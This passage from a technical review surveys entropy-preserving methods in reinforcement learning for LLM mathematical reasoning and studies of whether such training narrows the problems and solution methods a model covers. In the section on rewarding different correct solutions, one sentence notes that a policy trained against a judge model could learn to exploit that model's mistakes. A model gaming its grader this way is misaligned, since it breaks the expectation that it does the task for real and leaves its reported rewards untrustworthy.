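Xu and colleagues added a stronger baseline, GRPO with a single update per batch. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 50.1%, compared with 45.5% for GRPO with eight updates, 50.7% for Clip-Cov and 50.5% for KL-Cov. On Qwen3-4B-Base, single-update GRPO also scored 50.1%. The paper lists lower averages for the two covariance methods on this model, but each method's scores on the six benchmarks average 50.3%. For these models, using fresh samples for each update was enough to get most of the benefit.

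Clip-Cov does not prevent every crash. In one 7-billion-parameter run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on the MATH sample fell from 60.8% or 72.8% (the paper gives both figures) to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000, and responses ran to the token limit. Once nearly every rollout fails, most advantages are zero, so neither the reward nor Clip-Cov can do much to restore the model.

### Changing the weight of each token

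*Revisiting Entropy* attributes collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, so it adjusts their weight in the loss relative to that of tokens with negative advantages. It reports that this controls entropy and improves benchmark scores.

The remedy shrinks the first update most on hard questions. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves a question with probability p, positive advantages contribute a fraction 1 − p of the expected first update on that question. Halving their weight would cut that update by 45% on a question with a 10% success rate, but by only 5% on one with a 90% success rate. Training on easy questions usually reduces entropy the most, so this calculation does not explain why the remedy works. Its benefit may come from later updates on the same batch or from clipping.

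STARE, from Luo and colleagues, makes a narrower change. It multiplies the weight of the least likely 10% of tokens in responses with positive advantages by 1.1. Reinforcing most of these tokens raises entropy. The extra weight applies only while the batch's average entropy is below 0.3. A second version also multiplies the weight of the least likely tokens in wrong responses by 0.9.

Luo and colleagues tested how strong the change has to be. Without the entropy target, a factor of 1.01 already slowed the decline, 1.05 made entropy rise steadily, and 2 made it diverge. With the target, factors from 1.05 to 1.5 all kept entropy in the intended range. Unlike a bonus, STARE can reinforce only tokens that the model sampled in a successful response. This partly protects against noise, but a rare, pointless token in a correct response still gets the extra weight.

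On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), by Xu and colleagues, balances each batch instead of aiming for a fixed level. It estimates how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy, adds up the increases I and the decreases D, and calculates

$$\lambda=\frac{D-I}{D+I}$$

It then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If the increases total 4 and the decreases total 6, λ is 0.2 and both totals become 4.8.

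OPEFO improved on single-update GRPO by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.8 for Qwen3-4B-Base, and kept entropy steady. The result is harder to interpret because the correction was so small, with an average λ of only 0.001. A run with λ fixed at that value scored 49.8%, no better than GRPO, so the gain must come from changes in λ during training, or partly from chance differences between runs.

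Li, Wang and colleagues developed Entrocraft to make entropy follow a curve chosen in advance. It uses rejection sampling to discard some whole responses before the update, rather than reweighting tokens. Their formula relates the change in entropy to a response's advantage and likelihood. By this formula, discarding some correct, high-probability responses would slow the fall in entropy, though the model would also learn less from its successes.

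### Forking tokens

At most positions in a response, the model has little choice about the next token. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, found that a small minority of high-entropy tokens mark the points where the reasoning can branch, and that these tokens account for most of the gains from training. Wang and colleagues then trained on only those tokens, a method known as the 80/20 Rule.

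The policy gradient helps explain why so few tokens matter. When the model samples a token with probability π, the update changes that token's logit in proportion to 1 − π. At a position with two equally likely tokens, the average change is 0.5 × the advantage × the step size. Where one token has probability 0.99, the factor is about 0.02 instead of 0.5, so the average change is 1/25 as large. Ignoring near-certain positions therefore removes many tokens but a much smaller share of the learning signal.

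Training only at forks does not by itself keep several branches likely, because the reward can still favour the more likely branch. The accuracy gains are also modest. Luo and colleagues cite scores from earlier papers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which the 80/20 Rule averages 47.9%, DAPO 47.2% and GRPO 43.8%. Their own improved GRPO baseline reached 49.1%.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, apply an entropy bonus mainly at such forks. Their method, Position-Aware Entropy Calibration, works in four steps:

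1. At each position, it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability, and calculates entropy within that set. In the example with 100,000 senseless tokens, a cut-off of 0.95 would leave just the natural word and the useful alternative.
2. It scores the position by how uncertain the choice is and how close the two leading tokens are:

$$s=\frac{\mathcal H'}{\log n}+0.3\times\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

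3. It gives high-scoring positions more weight in the bonus. The weights change gradually, so other positions are not excluded completely.
4. It adds a penalty if the weighted entropy falls below a set fraction of its level early in training.

In the formula, ℋ′ is the entropy within the set, n is the number of tokens in it, and p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. The positions with high weights often contained words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let".

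This design addresses both weaknesses of the plain bonus, which encourages senseless tokens and affects every position equally. Changing a threshold to spread the weight over more positions lowered average accuracy from 32.7% to 30.6%, close to GRPO's 30.3%. This supports the idea that it matters where entropy is increased.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature changes the rollouts without adding a term to the objective. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 reduces the rarer token's probability to about 0.0005, so the model has far fewer chances to learn from it.

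He et al. compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 on an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model. At 0.6, entropy was extremely low from the start or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and learning eventually stalled. At 1.0, the model improved more in the end. Their report is inconsistent about early training. According to its summary, the higher temperature initially gave lower test accuracy, but according to its detailed discussion, the lower temperature slowed early learning.

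He and colleagues also found that entropy still falls eventually at the higher temperature. Raising the temperature increases the starting entropy, but training still tends to reinforce likely answers. Both runs used adaptive entropy control, so the comparison doesn't show what temperature would do alone. In separate tests, larger batches and groups had little effect on the entropy curve.

Very high temperatures bring back the problem of senseless tokens. In the earlier example, a temperature of 1.2 would raise the probability of the useful alternative from 9% to 11%, but that of the senseless tokens from 1% to 12%.

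### How large are the gains?

The table compares each of three methods from 2026 with the strongest relevant baseline in its paper. Scores are average accuracy on five or six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Starting model | Baseline | Baseline score | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved GRPO | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| STARE | Qwen2.5-32B | Improved GRPO | 56.1% | 60.7% |
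| STARE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| OPEFO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 52.4% |
| OPEFO | Qwen3-4B-Base | KL-Cov | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| PAEC | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Adaptive entropy bonus | 32.4% | 32.7% |

STARE has the best evidence of a lasting effect. Over 5,000 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the GRPO baseline's accuracy peaked around step 1,000, while STARE's kept rising. But STARE is only slightly ahead of JustRL, the simple recipe with a higher clipping limit and no entropy bonus.

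PAEC's advantage is clearer in majority voting, where the most common of several answers counts as the model's answer. It scored 41.6%, compared with 38.7% for the adaptive bonus and 35.5% for GRPO. PAEC solved three more AIME problems than the adaptive bonus, which accounts for about 2.0 points of its 2.9-point lead.

All of these models belong to the Qwen family or derive from it, so the results may not carry over to other base models. The baselines also vary by more than any gain in the table. GRPO scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B range from 43.8% to 50.1% on the same six benchmarks, partly because of differences in token limits, sampling and training data. Xu and colleagues also selected each method's best checkpoint using the test benchmarks, which tends to inflate scores.

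### Entropy in correct and failed responses

Every method that targets average entropy assumes that the average is worth preserving. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu et al.) challenges this assumption. In its Qwen2.5-3B runs, KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training than Clip-Cov but averaged 23.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 27.8% for Clip-Cov and 24.4% for GRPO. At 7B, KL-Cov had the highest average, 35.7%. Each setting had one seed, so the rankings are uncertain, but entropy did not predict them at either size.

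Their alternative is the three-part split of response entropy described earlier. If Y is a complete response to question x, R is its reward of 0 or 1, and p is the chance of a correct answer, then

$$H(Y\mid x)=H(R\mid x)+p\,H(Y\mid R=1,x)+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid R=0,x)$$

Only the middle term, the variety among correct responses, directly measures whether the model still has several ways to succeed.

Training logs usually report token entropy averaged over correct and failed responses together. Suppose it is 0.2 in correct responses and 0.4 in failed ones. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.22. A method with a target of 0.3 would then push entropy up, although neither kind of response had become less varied.

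Yu and colleagues found that failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. The difference remained when they compared responses to the same questions, although it was not statistically clear for two models. Higher average entropy can therefore come from keeping the model uncertain where it fails.

Even variety among correct responses may be only variety in wording. This is why Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by strategy. A language model did the grouping, and the team checked its work against human judgements. They convert the entropy of the strategies, H(Z), into an effective number:

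$$N_{\text{eff}}=e^{H(Z)}$$

Two strategies with odds of 2:1 count as 1.89 effective strategies. If training widens the odds to 4:1, they count as 1.65, so the model has kept 87% of its effective variety. The trained models for which Yu and colleagues had enough data kept between 84% and 99.9% of theirs. Models trained with EP-GRPO, which uses token entropy to adjust advantages, kept the most at both model sizes, but their average accuracy was slightly below that of models trained with GRPO, so preserving more strategies doesn't necessarily improve accuracy on a single attempt.

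### Rewarding different correct solutions

A more selective approach is to reward variety only among correct solutions. Suppose eight rollouts are all correct, seven using strategy A and one using B. An ordinary reward gives them all an advantage of zero. If each response received a bonus of 0.1 times the share of the group that used a different strategy, each A response would get 0.0125 and the B response would get 0.0875, so training would favour the rarer strategy.

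GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would turn this small difference into advantages of +2.65 for B and −0.38 for each use of A. The model could then abandon a reliable strategy merely because it was common. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be about +0.07 and −0.01.

The reward also needs a dependable way to recognise different strategies. MARA, the bonus for correct answers that are unlikely under the reference model, can favour odd wording in long solutions. Memory-R+ rewards responses that differ from stored failures, but a different response isn't necessarily better. Grouping solutions by strategy comes closer to the goal, but another model would have to judge every rollout, and the policy could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues used their grouping only to measure variety, so it is untested as a training reward.

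## Does the loss of variety narrow what a model can solve?

In many RLVR runs, the loss of variety narrows what a model can solve. The trained model often solves fewer problems than its starting model when both get hundreds of attempts per problem. In other runs the trained model solves more, and researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds ability or only makes existing solutions more likely.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three things as one:

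- **Variety of wording** is the number of ways a model phrases the same solution.
- **Variety of method** is the number of different approaches it takes to a problem.
- **Coverage** is the number of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts, usually measured by pass@k at large k.

A model can have full coverage even if it solves every problem with one method and in the same words. But a method that disappears because it is rarely needed may be the only one that works on some harder problem, so losing methods can eventually reduce coverage.

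Coverage depends on the number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution becomes strictly impossible. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

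Suppose a test has 60 easier problems that a base model solves 20% of the time and 40 harder ones that it solves 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 54.0% |
| 8 | 55.9% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 89.0% | 60.3% |
| 256 | 99.8% | 61.0% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at the tenth attempt. The harder problems contributed only 0.8 points to the base model's pass@1, so losing them barely affects average accuracy.

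Ordinary training could produce this result. A group of 16 rollouts contains a correct answer 97% of the time for an easier problem but only 28% of the time for a harder one. Most of the learning signal comes from the easier problems, and because the model uses the same weights for both, learning from the easier ones can make the rare solutions to the harder ones even rarer.

### The evidence that base models catch up

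*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared coverage before and after training. The mathematics experiments used zero RL models: the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B models from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Dr. GRPO team. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and usually 128 on four other benchmarks.

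The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before training and 19 afterwards, all among the original 23.

Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although the models tested there had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation. In one block of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

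Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions more efficiently but does not create new reasoning. As further evidence, they show that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's responses, though they tested only two AIME problems.

The change was more gradual in their own training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on the 500-problem sample of MATH.

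| Training steps | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH sample, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose another 3.2 points and coverage fell 4.4 points. In the team's comparison of six algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on the MATH sample at k = 256, and three did so on the competition problems. Base models therefore do not always do better at large k, at least early in training.

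Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Pass@k improved slightly when the trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its entropy matched the base model's, but the gap did not close. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Guessing also favours the model whose wrong answers vary more, usually the base model.

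Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning by reading the correct responses to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining AIME problems.

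These samples are small, but guessing can't easily explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a set of tests. Guessing is a much more serious concern for multiple-choice questions, which some later studies include.

### Longer training and other tasks

Critics also argue that short runs on familiar mathematics give a model little chance to discover anything. NVIDIA's ProRL project tested this by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for much longer on a wider range of tasks. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight successive runs on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with the reference resets discussed earlier. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

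These gains are in average performance, so they do not show whether training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Some of the puzzle gain also came from formatting, because the starting model tended to put its answers in a LaTeX box instead of the required tags.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, measured how many questions its models could solve at least once in 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On AIME 2024, the first version solved 25 of 30 problems with 8,192 attempts at each, while the starting model solved 28.

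The ratio of 175 to 48 overstates the imbalance, because the starting model already solved three-quarters of the questions, leaving far fewer to gain than to lose. After training, the model no longer solved 6.8% of the questions it had solved before, and it newly solved 5.7% of those it had not. Coverage still fell overall, so long training alone did not remove the problem.

Results varied widely between puzzles:

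| Puzzle | First attempt, before → after training | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring (hard version) | 12% → 96% | Both models reach 100% |
| Counting legs | 4% → 28% | Starting model leads, 40% to 30% |
| Three others, including a larger graph-colouring task | – | ProRL keeps its lead at every number of attempts tested |

The last row gives some support to ProRL's claim that RLVR adds most where pretraining left a model weak. So does Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding model, whose coverage grew when it applied a strategy learned on easier graphs to the hard ones.

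### Zero RL runs in which coverage grew

*SimpleRL-Zoo* reports the clearest gain from zero RL. After zero RL, Mistral-Small-24B's pass@k was 13 to 30 points higher than its base model's at every k up to 128, averaged over AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. During training, its pass@1 also rose above the base model's pass@8. *SimpleRL-Zoo* concludes that zero RL improves reasoning rather than just reranking answers the model already gives.

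Yue and colleagues found the opposite for the same project's Qwen and Llama models. Mistral-Small-24B had more to learn, since before training it almost never checked its work. Its base model might also catch up with the trained model if given more than 128 attempts. The two tests together have only 70 problems.

Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 early in Ring-Zero's training and found that it rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a discovery phase, in which the model finds reasoning patterns that pretraining left dormant, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it learns to use them reliably. They still regard pretrained knowledge as a rigid upper limit on what zero RL can reach.

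However, some of the early rise could come from learning the format. A base model that solves a problem but doesn't finish properly, or puts its answer where the checker can't find it, gets no credit. Once it learns the format, its measured coverage rises even if its reasoning has not changed.

### Losing methods on problems still solved

Counting the different methods a model finds requires a task where every valid solution is known. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution and merge those that differ only in the order of a sum or product, so the count reflects methods rather than wording. Zhou and Li trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 new puzzles.

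| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage and variety of methods both rose and then fell during training. The final model looks broader than the base model but much narrower than the checkpoint at step 50, so whether training appears to have narrowed the model depends on which of the two it is compared with. Zhou and Li start their comparison at step 50 because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format.

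The model lost solution methods even on puzzles it could still solve. On the 58 puzzles it solved at both step 50 and step 275, the average share of solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%. It solved another 33 puzzles at step 50 but not at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

Zhou and Li then tested whether the model could still complete the solutions it had stopped producing. They identified 28 openings, each a first number and operation, that had led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these openings, the later model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier one, so what it had lost was mostly the ability to choose the first step.

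This is easier to show on Countdown than on most tasks, because only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain after the opening. On longer problems, the team gave trained models first calculations that the base model had used but the trained models no longer did. The trained models went on to reach a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on the MATH sample, so they kept much of their ability to solve problems from those openings too.

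The same paper also examined *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@64 hardly changed, at 75.4% before training and 76.0% after, although the model's solutions became much more alike. The share of distinct calculation sequences fell from 78% to 44%, and the first calculation became more predictable. These are imperfect measures of method, because one plan can lead to several sequences of calculations.

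For example, one GSM8K problem asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given this year's final count. The base model worked backwards from that count in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts and usually set up an equation instead.

The model's starting point seems to matter. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and preference training, RLVR raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, with only a small fall in the variety of first calculations. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach methods directly through examples. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning kept or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four.

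### Why GRPO seldom restores a missing solution

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *你的模型越训越「不敢想」*, describes a theoretical explanation from the University of Hong Kong. The team's paper, *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, treats each complete response as one option with its own logit. For a response y that does not appear in the group, the policy gradient changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_y\ \propto\ -\pi_y\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i$$

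GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so training does not directly raise the probability of a correct solution that the model did not sample. If training gives correct responses less weight, the sum becomes negative, and the probability of every unsampled response rises in proportion to its current value. This encourages exploration but does not direct it toward correct solutions, because wrong responses also become more likely.

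The experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Extra weight on correct responses led to entropy collapse and the worst results at large k. Reducing that weight improved exploration, but training then tended to collapse late in the run.

The team's method, A-GRAE, therefore reduces the weight of correct responses early in training and relaxes the reduction later, while shifting emphasis from easy problems to hard ones. Adding it to DAPO raised average pass@k on AIME 2025, taken over values of k from 1 to 256, from 52.2% to 53.3%. The gain is small, and pass@k measures coverage rather than the number of solution methods.

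### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid reinforcing individual tokens altogether. At each step, the algorithm makes N copies of the model, adds random noise ε_i to the weights of each and measures their average rewards. It then moves the original weights θ towards the noise that helped:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here z_i is a copy's reward, normalised as in GRPO, and α sets the step size. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared this method (ES) with GRPO using equal compute. They trained three instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and one distilled model on harder mathematics, so none of the runs was zero RL. The table gives averages over six varied benchmarks for the instruction-tuned models and over four mathematics benchmarks for the distilled model.

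| Starting model | pass@1: before | GRPO | ES | pass@32: before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

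GRPO always had higher pass@1, while evolution strategies always had higher pass@32. In the harder setting, GRPO also ended with higher pass@32 than its starting model, so it did not always reduce coverage.

Two of the six varied benchmarks are multiple-choice, where pass@32 is a poor measure of ability. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the smallest model before training scored 21.4% with one attempt, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 94.4% with 32 attempts. Without these two benchmarks, evolution strategies still lead GRPO by 1.1 to 2.7 points at k = 32 for the first three models.

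In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for evolution strategies in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with up to 128 attempts. On GSM8K, evolution strategies usually matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and beat it with more. The larger models did start from base models, but the researchers compared their results with checkpoints from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and the Dr. GRPO team, so differences in training recipe may explain some of the gap.

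Hayes and colleagues suggest that the method favours weights that still work after small random changes, and that these weights support a broader set of solutions. Ba and colleagues prove that sampling once from each of several different copies succeeds at least as often as taking the same number of samples from one model whose accuracy equals the copies' average. For example, two copies that solve a problem 10% and 50% of the time succeed at least once in 55% of cases, compared with 51% for two attempts at 30%. However, the finished model is a single set of weights and keeps this advantage only under further conditions. Neither study counted solution methods.

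### When a narrower output is a gain

Losing variety in wording does little harm if the model keeps its range of methods, and it can make responses easier to read and check. Answers can also become less varied even as wording becomes more varied. Wu and colleagues found that some models had higher average token entropy after training, but their final answers were more concentrated.

Losing methods can also be useful when the lost ones are unreliable or needlessly long. If a user wants one answer and can't check it, a model that is right 54% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 13% of the time but would solve every problem given enough attempts. Reliability also saves computation. On the hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on its first attempt. A model with a 12% chance per attempt on every question would need about 25 attempts to do as well.

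Coverage matters more when a program can recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones, as with software tests or computer-checked proofs. Zhou and Li recovered some coverage after training. Splitting 64 attempts between the checkpoints at steps 50 and 275 nearly doubled the share of Countdown solutions found, from 11% to 21%, but average accuracy fell from 28% to 16%. Blending some of the later model's layers with those from step 50 raised the share to 15% without lowering accuracy.

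Coverage also matters for further reinforcement learning, which can reinforce only the solutions that the model still samples.
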